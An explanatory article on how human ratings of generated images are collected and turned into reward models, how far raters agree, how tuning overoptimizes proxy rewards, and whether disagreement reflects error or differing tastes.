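# Disagreement among people who rate generated images, and whether one human standard exists

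## How human ratings become the standard for image generators

A text-to-image generator, such as DALL-E, Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, is a machine learning model that produces a picture to match a written description, called the prompt. Most generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can produce many images, some much better than others.

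Developers first train a generator on huge collections of captioned images, many of them from the web. The generator learns which pictures go with which words, but much less about which of two plausible pictures a person would prefer. After this stage, generators miscount objects, distort limbs and produce styles that few people like. So developers collect human ratings of generated images, train another model to predict those ratings, and tune the generator until its images score well. They then use human judgement again to test whether the tuning helped or went too far. But people who rate the same images often disagree, which makes it unclear what that test measures.

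### Collecting the ratings

A rater is anyone who judges generated images, and the simplest rating task is choosing between two. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where people typed their own prompts, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the person chose again. Their experiments used a version of the dataset with 583,747 training examples from 4,375 people. These raters were prompt authors, meaning they wrote the prompt and wanted the image. Other datasets rely on third-party raters, who know only the prompt's text.

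Ranking several images at once yields more comparisons per prompt than choosing between two. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired third-party raters through a data company and gave them between four and nine images per prompt. The raters scored each image on how well it matched the prompt, how well formed it looked and whether it was harmless, then ranked the images from best to worst. A ranking of k images without ties contains k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine images give 36. The team obtained 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts. The raters also had instructions for weighing the criteria when they conflicted, so part of the standard came from whoever wrote the instructions.

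Raters can also judge one image at a time, using a scale with a few labelled points or a slider from, say, 0 to 100. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 37 papers on image generators and found human evaluation in only 20. Ten of them asked raters to choose the best image, nine asked for a ranking, and three used a 3- or 5-point scale. Otani and colleagues argue that comparison is easier for raters and tends to give more consistent answers, but an image can win merely because its rival was weak. Scales avoid that problem, but their ratings are noisier, and one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

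### From ratings to a score

Tuning needs scores for far more images than people could look at, so developers train a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score an image and its prompt together. PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on their app's data, converts the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers and computes the score from how similar the lists are. Recent reward models are much larger. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) started with a 27-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, and trained it on about five million votes from Arena, a public site where users compare the outputs of rival generators.

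What connects scores to choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula. If image A has score r_A and image B has score r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If image A scores 1.2 and image B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the probability that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

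Training uses the formula in reverse, working from the raters' recorded choices back to scores. The reward model's scores are poor at first, and each choice adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to it. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 when a rater picks A and 1.17 when a rater picks B. The training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over all the votes. Xu and colleagues use exactly this penalty, and Kirstain and colleagues use an equivalent one in which a tie counts as half a vote for each image.

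Suppose that 100 raters see the same pair and 69 of them pick A. A gap of 0.8 fits those votes perfectly, whether every rater wavered and leaned towards A to the same degree or 69 firmly wanted A and the other 31 firmly wanted B. With one score per image, the formula treats the two situations alike. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the usual reading explicitly. It uses the Thurstone model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry, and treats human choices as noisy observations of a single underlying reward. A tally of votes on a pair cannot test that assumption.

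### Tuning, and tuning too far

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the generator. A developer generates n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues adjusted the generator itself. They calculated how small changes to its weights would alter the score, then changed the weights in the direction that raised it. Other teams use reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces batches of images and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

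Whatever the method, the score that the developer raises is the proxy reward, and the judgement it stands in for is the gold standard. At first the two rise together, because the easiest ways to score higher are real improvements. Later the gold standard levels off and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Overoptimization is tuning past the point where raising the proxy reward also raises the gold standard. Many papers on images call it reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines as optimizing an imperfect proxy until performance on the true objective gets worse.

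*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports an example from a language model trained with written marking criteria as the reward. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had fallen below that by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. Ban and colleagues report the same pattern for images. When they tuned the generator FLUX.2-dev on their own reward model alone, or on PickScore alone, the reward kept increasing while actual quality soon levelled off and then dropped.

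Whether an imperfect proxy produces this curve depends on whether its errors favour the outputs that tuning selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example of one that does not, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is right, so picking the top-ranked output does no harm.

The standard measurements of the curve come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of language models. Human labels in the quantity they needed would have cost too much, so they replaced the humans. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, optimized against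 the proxies, and read off the gold score along the way. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from those of the untuned model. For best-of-n this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient a sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and b sets how fast the damage builds up. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at d = a/b.

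With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, equivalent to picking the best of about 150 outputs. Picking the best of 60,000 (d of about 3.2) gives only two thirds of the peak gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(a − b·log d). Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so more optimization was possible before the gain declined.

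Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to optimization pushing outputs away from the kind the proxy was trained on, where its scores predict the gold score poorly. Random error in the proxy would not by itself explain the fall. They show that if the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on it would still raise the gold score, though by less, because some outputs would be chosen for their noise.

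Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much tuning a given amount of data can support. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the limit set by the data rises by only about 40%. The same law held when they made the labels noisy by drawing choices at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula. But the noisy labels were all based on one gold reward, so their model doesn't cover raters who want different things.

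Gao and colleagues use a model as their gold standard. It gives one answer to every question, so they don't have to ask whose standard it is. They say they did not study a second kind of overoptimization, which comes from a mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. That mismatch is hard to leave out when studying generated images.

### Two stand-ins for the gold standard

Researchers who tune image generators check the result in one of two ways, and many do both.

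An easy way to test for overoptimization is to score the images with a second reward model that was not used in tuning. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes an early version, which tunes on a reward model called HPSv2 and then checks whether scores on PickScore also improve. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, used this kind of test, known as cross-reward generalization, as their measure of overoptimization. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, prefer it to visual inspection by people, which they consider unreliable and hard to quantify. They count the share of images that improve on every reward model and the share that get worse on every one. Yet they define reward hacking as scores going up while humans judge the images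 to be worse, so human judgment is still the standard by their own definition. The second model may also have the same weaknesses as the one used in tuning. Hong and colleagues found that several reward models performed close to chance at telling clean images from malformed ones.

The expensive way to judge a generator is to ask a panel of people. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, first scored their tuned generator with held-out reward models. They then ran pairwise human comparisons on 30 prompts, because they think reward models cannot fully settle whether images are better. *Z-Reward* (2026) reports a similar check, in which raters compared images without knowing which generator had made them. The public can also serve as the panel. Ban and colleagues added further rewards to guard against overoptimization, and Arena's users then placed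 their tuned FLUX.2-dev 69 Elo points above the original. On the usual Elo scale, that means the tuned version would win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original.

Both checks represent the judgement of particular people. PickScore reflects the choices of people who came to a web app through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. ImageReward, the model that Xu's team trained, reflects the judgements of hired raters, most with a college-level education, who followed written instructions. Testing a generator with either model is an indirect way of consulting those people. Panels vary just as much in their membership. The "expert" raters used by Kirstain's team were the researchers' friends and colleagues.

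### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of whether raters share a standard is raw agreement. When raters choose between two images, this is called pairwise agreement, the share of image pairs on which two raters choose the same image. But two raters who choose at random will still agree about half the time.

Chance-corrected statistics deal with this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would bring:

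corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and negative values mean less. Fleiss' kappa applies this formula to any number of raters who sort items into categories, and calculates the expected agreement from how often the raters use each category overall. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be calculated when some ratings are missing, and on a numerical scale it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

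Correcting for chance can give very different scores to raters with the same raw agreement. Suppose two raters each choose between a left and a right image in ten pairs, agree on eight, and between them choose left and right equally often. Raw agreement is 80%, expected agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 (alpha, which adjusts for the small sample, is 0.62). The same raters then check ten single images for artifacts, visible generation flaws such as a malformed hand. Both pass eight of the images, and only one of them reports a flaw on each of the other two, so they never agree that an image is flawed. Raw agreement is again 80%. But 90% of all their judgments were "no flaw", so expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and kappa is −0.11 (alpha is −0.06).

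Otani and colleagues found no agreement statistic in any of the papers they surveyed. When researchers do report agreement, it is often modest. For example, the raters hired by Xu and colleagues agreed with one another on 65% of pairs. Such figures show how much raters differ but not why, because careless raters and raters with firm but opposite tastes can produce the same agreement score.

### Four views of the human standard

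What a researcher should do about disagreement depends on what the human standard is, and there are four main views.

- People share one standard, and disagreement is error around it that more or better ratings would remove.
- The standard is the judgement of the prompt author, who alone knows what the image was for.
- There are many standards, one for each person or group, and a single score per image averages over them.
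- People share a standard for faults, such as artifacts and missing objects, but not for taste.

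## How often raters agree

All four views have to account for how often raters disagree, which depends on who the raters are and which images they compare. An agreement rate therefore means little without knowing the study's design.

### Two datasets from 2023

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 40 prompts and 778 pairs of images. Two hired raters chose the same image 65.3% of the time, as did a hired rater and a researcher. That is less than a third of the way from chance (50%) to full agreement. Two researchers chose the same image 71.2% of the time, but this higher figure is hard to interpret because the paper reports a spread of 11 points around it and the researchers had written the instructions that everyone followed.

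In the same results, a single hired rater matched the majority of hired raters on only 53.9% of pairs, which makes little sense because matching the majority should be easier than matching one other person. If 80 people in 100 prefer image A, a randomly chosen person sides with the majority 80% of the time, but agrees with another randomly chosen person only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The 53.9% figure is best ignored, since it may be a mistake or may come from a calculation that the paper doesn't describe.

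The images in that dataset came from Stable Diffusion, so raters were mostly choosing between closely related attempts at the same prompt. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) collected a much more varied dataset, HPD v2, for *Human Preference Score v2*. Each of the 400 groups in its test set has one image from each of nine generators, and 100 of the groups also include a real photograph. Ten raters ranked every group, which gives 15,300 pairs of images, each judged by ten people. Overall, two raters agreed on 78.1% of pairs, but the rate depended heavily on which generators had made the images.

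| Images compared in HPD v2 | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP | 61.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2 | 62.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 65.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and real photographs | 65.8% |
| DALL-E 2 and VQ-Diffusion | 80.8% |
| DALL-E 2 and GLIDE | 91.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 93.1% |

GLIDE was far worse than the leading generators of the time, and raters could easily tell. The two Stable Diffusion versions, CogView2 and DALL-E 2 were much closer to one another in quality. The six pairings of those four generators had agreement rates between 62% and 66%, averaging 65%, almost exactly what Xu and colleagues had found. So the 78% agreement in Wu's dataset needn't mean that its raters were more like-minded than Xu's, since it included more one-sided comparisons.

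Raters agree less when two images are close in quality, whether both are good or bad. FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP were both weak generators, and raters split more evenly over them than over any other pairing.

### The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy

A standard reward model predicts which of two images a rater will choose, but it doesn't know who the rater is. If raters disagree, even a perfect model will sometimes be wrong, and the agreement rate puts limits on how often.

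Take one pair of images, and let p be the share of raters who prefer the more popular one, so that p is at least one half. The best possible prediction is always the more popular image, and it is right with probability p. Two randomly chosen raters agree if both pick the popular image or both pick the other, so their agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

If every pair split raters in the same proportion, solving for p would give the best possible accuracy:

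p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If every pair of images divided raters about 78 to 22, raters would agree 65.3% of the time (a = 0.653), and a perfect predictor would be right 77.7% of the time.

When agreement varies between pairs, as it does in real data, 77.7% is an upper limit. The formula for p is a concave function of a, meaning that its graph bends downwards, so the average of p over a mixture of pairs is never higher than the value the formula gives for their average agreement.

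The best possible accuracy is lowest when raters are unanimous on some pairs and split 50–50 on the rest. To produce 65.3% agreement, 30.6% of pairs must be unanimous. A perfect predictor gets all of these right and half of the other 69.4%, for an accuracy of 65.3%. The best possible accuracy can't be lower than the agreement rate because, on any pair, the majority's share of raters, p, is never smaller than p² + (1 − p)², the chance that two raters agree. So for any agreement rate a, the best possible accuracy lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

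ImageReward predicted 65.14% of the choices in its own test set. If the hired raters' agreement rate applies to that set, the model was either about as accurate as any model could be or more than 12 points below that limit, depending on how evenly the disagreement was spread over the pairs. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 training prompts raised accuracy from 63.07% to 65.14%, which Xu and colleagues read as a sign that more data would help. But HPS v2, the reward model that Wu's team trained on several times as many comparisons, reached only 65.7% on the same test. This could mean that both models were close to the limit or that both missed the same influences on raters' choices.

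HPD v2 allows a more direct estimate, because ten people judged each pair. Raters agreed with each other 78.1% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 78.1% and 87.5%. Wu and colleagues also found that single raters matched the averaged ranking on 85.0% of pairs, towards the top of that range. This figure is slightly too high if each rater's own ranking counted towards the average. HPS v2 scored 83.3%.

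HPS v2's accuracy is higher than the 78.1% at which one person predicts another's choices. It learned from the choices of many raters and so picked up their common tendency, whereas any one rater also has preferences that the others don't share. A reward model can therefore exceed the human agreement rate without having any information about images that people lack. To exceed the ceiling set by raters' disagreement, it would need information about who was choosing.

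### How recruitment and filtering raise agreement

All of these figures come from raters who were selected, usually in part for agreement. Applicants to rate images for ImageReward studied the written instructions and took a test. Xu and colleagues calculated how often each applicant agreed with the researchers and with the applicants as a group, and did not hire those who scored low. Inspectors then checked every annotation and sent the ones they judged invalid to another rater.

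The 466 prompts in the test set came from the raters who agreed with the researchers most. This complicates the comparison between ImageReward's accuracy and the 65.3% agreement rate, which was measured on 40 other prompts. If the selected raters also agreed with one another more than hired raters in general did, the model was further below their agreement rate than a comparison with 65.3% suggests.

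Wu and colleagues were more lenient in choosing raters. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images, and a team of checkers compared the results with their own choices. Applicants who often disagreed with the checkers could still get the job if they explained their choices well, and 61% of applicants were hired. The raters had no special training in art.

HPDv3, a successor to HPD v2 with 1.17 million comparisons, had the strictest procedure for selecting raters. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe the dataset in *HPSv3*, and built it from HPD v2's prompts, images from newer generators and high-quality photographs. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images. Each applicant then judged 20 of those pairs, chosen at random, and had to match the artists' answers on at least 16.

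A person who agrees with the artists' verdict on 80% of pairs would pass this test about 63% of the time, while a person who agrees on 65% would pass about 12% of the time. The paper gives the artists' "convergence rate" as 80%. If this means that a typical artist matched the verdict on 80% of pairs, more than a third of the artists would have failed the test on a single attempt.

Screening removes careless raters. Otani and colleagues gave the same rating task to crowd workers recruited under different filters. Agreement on how real the images looked (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.11 among workers who only had to be adults with a good record on the platform, and 0.53 among workers with the platform's "Master" grade. The Masters also took about twice as long per task, 25 seconds against 12, so part of the improvement probably came from closer attention. But a test that counts matching answers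 rejects careful applicants with unusual taste along with careless ones.

Ma's team had 9 to 19 raters judge each pair and trained only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. The paper doesn't define confidence, and elsewhere it gives a 90% agreement threshold for the dataset. If confidence is the share of raters who chose the winning image, then only unanimous pairs passed the 95% cutoff, because even 18 votes out of 19 is only 94.7%.

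On that reading, a pair has a 63% chance of being kept by a panel of nine if 95% of suitable raters favour the same image, and a 4% chance if 70% do. The few 70-to-30 pairs that are kept get the same label as pairs on which all suitable raters would agree.

Ma and colleagues report an average convergence of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPD v2, and take the difference as evidence that HPDv3 is better built. Convergence must mean something other than pairwise agreement here, because Wu's team reported pairwise agreement of 78.1% for HPD v2. The entry test or a wider range of image quality could also have raised convergence, so the increase doesn't show that people in general agree more about the images in HPDv3.

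Because of this filtering, labels are scarcest for the pairs people find hardest to choose between. HPDv3 has one large exception, a part taken from Midjourney, where each label is the choice of the user who requested the images. HPD v2's training set also keeps its close pairs, but only one person ranked each group of images.

A single vote on a close pair carries little information. Telling a 55–45 split from an even one takes nearly 400 votes at 95% confidence, while detecting a 90–10 split takes only a handful. A reward model can partly compensate by combining votes on many similar pairs, if the dataset contains them.

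The shortage of labels on close pairs matters because tuning involves many such pairs. In best-of-n sampling, all n images come from the same generator and prompt, so once the obvious failures are excluded, the proxy reward has to rank images on which people would disagree. It still gives each a definite score, extrapolated largely from easier comparisons. If, for example, it gives higher scores to images with stronger contrast when people like the images about equally, the training data contain few labels that would correct it, and the generator will drift towards stronger contrast.

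### Current generators

The generators in the 2023 studies are now outdated. They often produced mangled hands or left out objects, and raters agree easily when images differ in these ways, so people might agree less now. Rebules (2026), in *Best AI Image Models 2026*, says they do. Her article reports a blind test by Everypixel, a company that sells access to image generators, in which 13 production professionals made 863 choices among real photographs and the outputs of three generators. When the professionals compared photographs directly with images from GPT Image 2, they found the photograph more plausible 51.7% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

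But raters can agree completely even when two generators split the votes evenly. Suppose everyone prefers generator A's image on half the prompts and generator B's on the other half. Each generator then wins 50% of the votes. In general, if one generator wins a share W of the votes, average agreement on the pairs can be anywhere from W² + (1 − W)² to 100%. For the Everypixel result, the lower limit is 50.1%, so the vote share barely constrains how much the raters agreed.

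The same problem affects the large public voting sites, which have far more votes than any laboratory study. Arena had collected 4.27 million votes on text-to-image generators by January 19, 2026. The top three generators scored 1238, 1231 and 1227, and the fourth scored 1167. On the usual Elo scale, the leader would beat the runner-up 51% of the time and the fourth-placed generator 60% of the time. By late November, a score of 1296 earned 11th place, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's weekly rankings. These scores don't show how often two voters would agree about the same images. Arena's analysis covered over 4 million prompts, roughly one for every vote, so few image pairs can have had a second voter.

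More votes make the scores more precise but don't change this. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes several voting sites, including one run by Alibaba that publishes a generator's score only after at least 10,000 anonymous comparisons. Voting sites also filter their data. Arena used a language model to find unsuitable prompts, such as requests for a video or a written résumé, and dropped about 15% of prompts. Strong generators then rose and weak ones fell, because votes on those prompts had been narrowing the gap between their scores. This filter sorts prompts by their content, so it doesn't directly favour popular opinions. BudgetPixel, a small commercial voting site, checks the voters and discards votes that miss the expected answer on calibration pairs.

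*Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024), a paper from the data company Rapidata, describes a study in which 144,292 people from 145 countries compared images from four generators. Each pair received 26 votes for each question, enough to measure agreement, but the paper reports only the generators' overall scores. On the question of which image people preferred, these scores imply that the best generator, Flux.1, beat the worst, Stable Diffusion 3, in about 58% of votes. That modest lead is compatible with any agreement rate from 51% upwards.

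Agreement rates for recent systems come from smaller studies, and some are high. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three raters each compared the same 400 pairs of images. One image in each pair came from a newly tuned generator, and the other came from the original generator or a version tuned differently. When two raters both chose an image, they chose the same one 83.8% of the time. That figure excludes every pair that either rater called a tie, and those were probably the close ones. With ties counted as a third answer, Fleiss' kappa for the three raters was 0.49.

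*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) found similar agreement on images made from ideas proposed by different language models. Three people judged each of 160 pairs and were unanimous on 73.8% of them. On nearly all the others they split two to one, so any two judges agreed about 82% of the time. The images in a pair differed in their whole concept, which probably made choosing easier than it is between two polished versions of one scene.

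*ATune* (2026), at the low end of agreement, describes a system that retouches photographs by adjusting the controls of an editing program. Crowd workers compared its edits with other methods' edits of the same photographs, including some by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Over 1,837 pairs, one rater matched the majority of the others 67.3% of the time, excluding ties, which made up 9.8% of the answers. Two individual raters would probably have agreed less often. These were edited photographs rather than images generated from a prompt, but they show how often raters agree when both images have the same content and neither has an obvious defect.

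Since no predictor can exceed the ceiling, a predictor's accuracy also sets a lower limit on how often people agree. *Generation Navigator* (2026) tested an automated reviewer against eight people and found that it matched their choices on about 70.3% of the pairs without a tie. The ceiling for those pairs must therefore be at least 70.3%, and agreement between people at least 58%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 320 human judgements. It is consistent with the 65% from 2023, and also with a considerably higher rate.

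Differences in the task make any trend across these studies harder to see. Otani and colleagues found that agreement (alpha) on how real an image looked fell from 0.41 for ordinary photo captions to 0.13 for DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) reports that automated judges matched its labels on 47% to 66% of image pairs from one prompt source, while the best judge reached 78.5% on another. The question raters are asked also matters. In *SVGFaith* (2026), raters judged only how faithfully drawings followed their prompts, and one rater matched the other two on 87.3% of the pairs where those two agreed.

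There is no good evidence that agreement has fallen in general as generators improved. The recent rates run from below 67% to about 84%, well inside the range that HPD v2 already showed in 2023, and none of the studies repeated an earlier design with newer generators. The recent rates fit the older pattern, in which agreement depends on how different the two images are. Rebules may well be right about comparisons between the best generators, where obvious failures have become rarer. But raters in 2023 already agreed on only 62% to 66% of pairs when the generators were close, so the change may be in how often people face such close choices.

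## The case for one shared standard, with disagreement treated as error

People can share a standard and still disagree about a close pair of images, just as people estimating the length of a room by eye give different answers about the same length. On this view, a rating is the image's true quality plus an error that varies from rater to rater, and averaging enough ratings removes the error. A test for overoptimization, or whether tuning went too far, therefore still has one right answer, and a developer whose raters disagree just needs more of them to find it.

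### How averaging removes error

In symbols, the rating that rater j gives to image i is

x_ij = q_i + e_ij

where q_i is the image's quality and e_ij is an error unrelated to the quality or to other raters' errors. If V_q is the variance of quality across images and V_e the variance of the errors, two raters' ratings correlate at r = V_q/(V_q + V_e). Averaging over k raters leaves V_q unchanged and divides V_e by k. The reliability of the average, meaning the share of its variance that comes from quality, is therefore

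V_q / (V_q + V_e/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. Reliability is also the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate panels of k raters.

If any two raters correlate at only 0.20, the average of ten raters has a reliability of 0.71, and the average of 48 has a reliability of 0.92. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women, in two groups of about 48, rate 100 abstract paintings on a seven-point scale. Raters in the same group correlated at about 0.2, and each group's average had a reliability of 0.92.

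The average rating becomes almost perfectly repeatable with larger panels. Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, recruited 757 people online to rate the beauty of photographs from OASIS, a public set of 900 pictures of people, animals, objects and scenes. Each person rated 225 photographs from 1 to 7. They then split the raters at random into two halves, averaged each half's ratings of every photograph, and correlated the two sets of averages. The mean correlation over 1,000 splits was 0.976, yet one person's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.40, and some pairs correlated negatively. Given that correlation between individuals, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of about 0.98 between the averages of half-panels of 95, the average size in the study.

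The averages also differed little between groups of people. Men's and women's average ratings correlated at 0.94, although women rated 12 of the 14 pictures of nude couples more than a point higher than men did. A correlation across 900 photographs can be very high even when two groups consistently differ on a few of them.

### Precise averages without agreement

The Spearman-Brown formula works the same way whatever the "error" consists of. One rater may give a watercolour a low rating by misclicking and another because he dislikes watercolours. As long as such dislikes vary independently between people, both average out across raters.

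Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, object to the common practice in psychology of reporting Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that measures the reliability of an average, as evidence that raters agree. Adding raters increases alpha even when agreement between them stays the same. A high alpha means that the panel's average is a good estimate of the population's average, but it does not show that people judge by the same standard. In the OASIS study, a smaller group rated some of the photographs twice, and much of the difference between people remained, which careless error would not explain.

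Leder's study contains a more direct test because it gave two groups different instructions. One group rated how much they themselves liked each painting, and the other rated how much people in general would like it. If both groups were perceiving one shared quality with some error, their averages, each with a reliability of 0.92, should have correlated at about 0.92. They correlated at 0.64. For photographs of faces, which the same women rated for attractiveness, the correlation was 0.98. So the women were good at judging which faces people find attractive, but much worse at judging which abstract paintings people like. The paintings had two highly reliable averages that ranked them differently, and the reliability of either average alone would not have revealed this.

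A defender of averaging can reply that a product for everyone needs only the average rating. A company that releases one generator has to choose one set of weights, and it wants people to like the images as much as possible overall, whether or not any user resembles the average user. A defender who makes this reply gives up the claim that people share a standard and defends the average as a sensible policy.

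Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen follow that policy in their study of four generators. They compare their raters' home continents with the distribution of the world's population, pool all the votes on each question into one ranking, and recommend Flux.1 as "the default choice for most applications". Their scores imply that Flux.1 beat DALL-E 3, the runner-up on preference, in about 55% of votes. That is enough to choose Flux.1 if a buyer can have only one generator and knows nothing about its users. But the ranking changes with the question, and pooling votes doesn't settle how much each question should count. Stable Diffusion 3 came last when raters chose the image they preferred and second when they chose the more plausible one.

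The reply also assumes that pooling people's choices gives the average of what they want. The mathematics of pooled scores, covered later, shows that this is often false.

### Discounting minority votes

If disagreement is error, developers can also try to find the wrong votes and give them less weight. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *When Preferences Diverge* with Adaptive-DPO, which builds on direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO tunes a generator on people's choices without training a separate reward model. For each pair of images, it adjusts the generator to favour the chosen image over the rejected one more strongly than the original version did.

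The team divided the minority labels in Pick-a-Pic into two kinds. Some are mistakes by raters who were lazy or misunderstood the task. For example, in a pair for the prompt "Dramatic image of the titanic sinking into a glass of water", the rejected image seemed to the team obviously better in quality or fidelity. Other minority labels reflect real differences of taste. The team asked 25 people which image was better in a pair showing a girl who used to be a cat, and they split 18 to 7. The dataset's label matched the choice of the seven. With only 25 people, the true share who prefer the majority's choice could be anywhere from about 51% to 88%. Pick-a-Pic's raters also wrote prompts, so the "minority" vote may have come from the one person who knew what the image was for.

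To measure the harm from minority labels, the team flipped some of the dataset's labels at random, so that the rejected image counted as the winner, and then tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ordinary DPO. The untuned generator had an average ImageReward score of −0.15. DPO raised this to 0.16 with the original labels but only to 0.00 with 20% of them flipped, a gain about half as large.

| Labels flipped | ImageReward after DPO | ImageReward after Adaptive-DPO |
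|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

Adaptive-DPO uses the generator itself to decide which labels to suspect. During tuning it keeps several copies of the generator: the current one and running averages of its earlier weights. For each labelled pair, every copy yields a number ℓ, which measures how much more strongly that copy favours the labelled winner than the original generator did. Two quantities follow from these numbers:

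c = 1 − the average of 1/(1 + exp(−ρ·ℓ)) over the copies

s = the variance of ℓ over the copies

The first is large when the copies disagree with the label, and the second is large when they disagree with one another. (The constant ρ, set to 15, adjusts the scale.) Multiplying them gives a suspicion score u = s·c, and the pair then counts in training with weight

W = 1 / (1 + k₁·u)

For Stable Diffusion 1.5 the team set k₁ to 10, so a pair with u = 0.1 counts half as much as a pair with u = 0, and one with u = 0.5 counts a sixth as much. A second adjustment trains the model to make more confident predictions on pairs with low suspicion scores. It adds little, since the ImageReward score was 0.43 with it and 0.41 without it.

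The team calls c "intra-annotator confidence" and s "inter-annotator stability", but neither uses any information about who cast a vote, whether that person votes consistently, or how anyone else judged the pair. Both rely only on the generator's own outputs, which are shaped mostly by the majority's votes. Because u is a product, a label that every copy contradicts equally strongly has almost no variance and keeps nearly its full weight. The method mainly discounts labels that the copies contradict by varying amounts, and there is no reason why these should be mistakes more often than matters of taste.

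Random flips are also an easy test because they shrink a majority without reversing it, as long as fewer than half the labels flip. If a share f of labels flips at random, a majority of size p becomes p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f. Flipping 20% of the votes on a 72-to-28 pair leaves a majority of 63%, so a large enough dataset still shows which image most people prefer. But real minority votes follow a pattern that the generator can learn. Someone who loves flat, poster-like illustration will keep voting for it, so these votes concentrate on certain images. Zhang and colleagues concede that their artificial minority differs from real ones, which they expect to depend on factors such as how hard the pair is to judge.

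They therefore also tuned on the original, unflipped labels. Adaptive-DPO again beat DPO, by 0.43 to 0.16 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 0.95 to 0.87 on the larger SDXL. Robust-DPO, a method designed for random label errors, reached only 0.20 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They take this as a sign that real minority votes are more than random noise. But Robust-DPO had hardly helped with the random flips either (0.03 with 20% flipped), so its weak result on real votes is little evidence of what those votes are.

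A more serious problem is that the team judged every generator with four automated scores (ImageReward, PickScore, HPS and an aesthetic score), all from models trained on pooled human ratings. PickScore was even trained on Pick-a-Pic itself. A model trained on pooled ratings mostly learns what the majority likes, so if Adaptive-DPO suppresses minority votes, these scores should rise whether those votes were mistakes or sincere preferences. The experiments therefore show that the method moves a generator closer to majority taste, but to show that it removes errors, the team would have needed to ask people, ideally including those whose votes it discounted.

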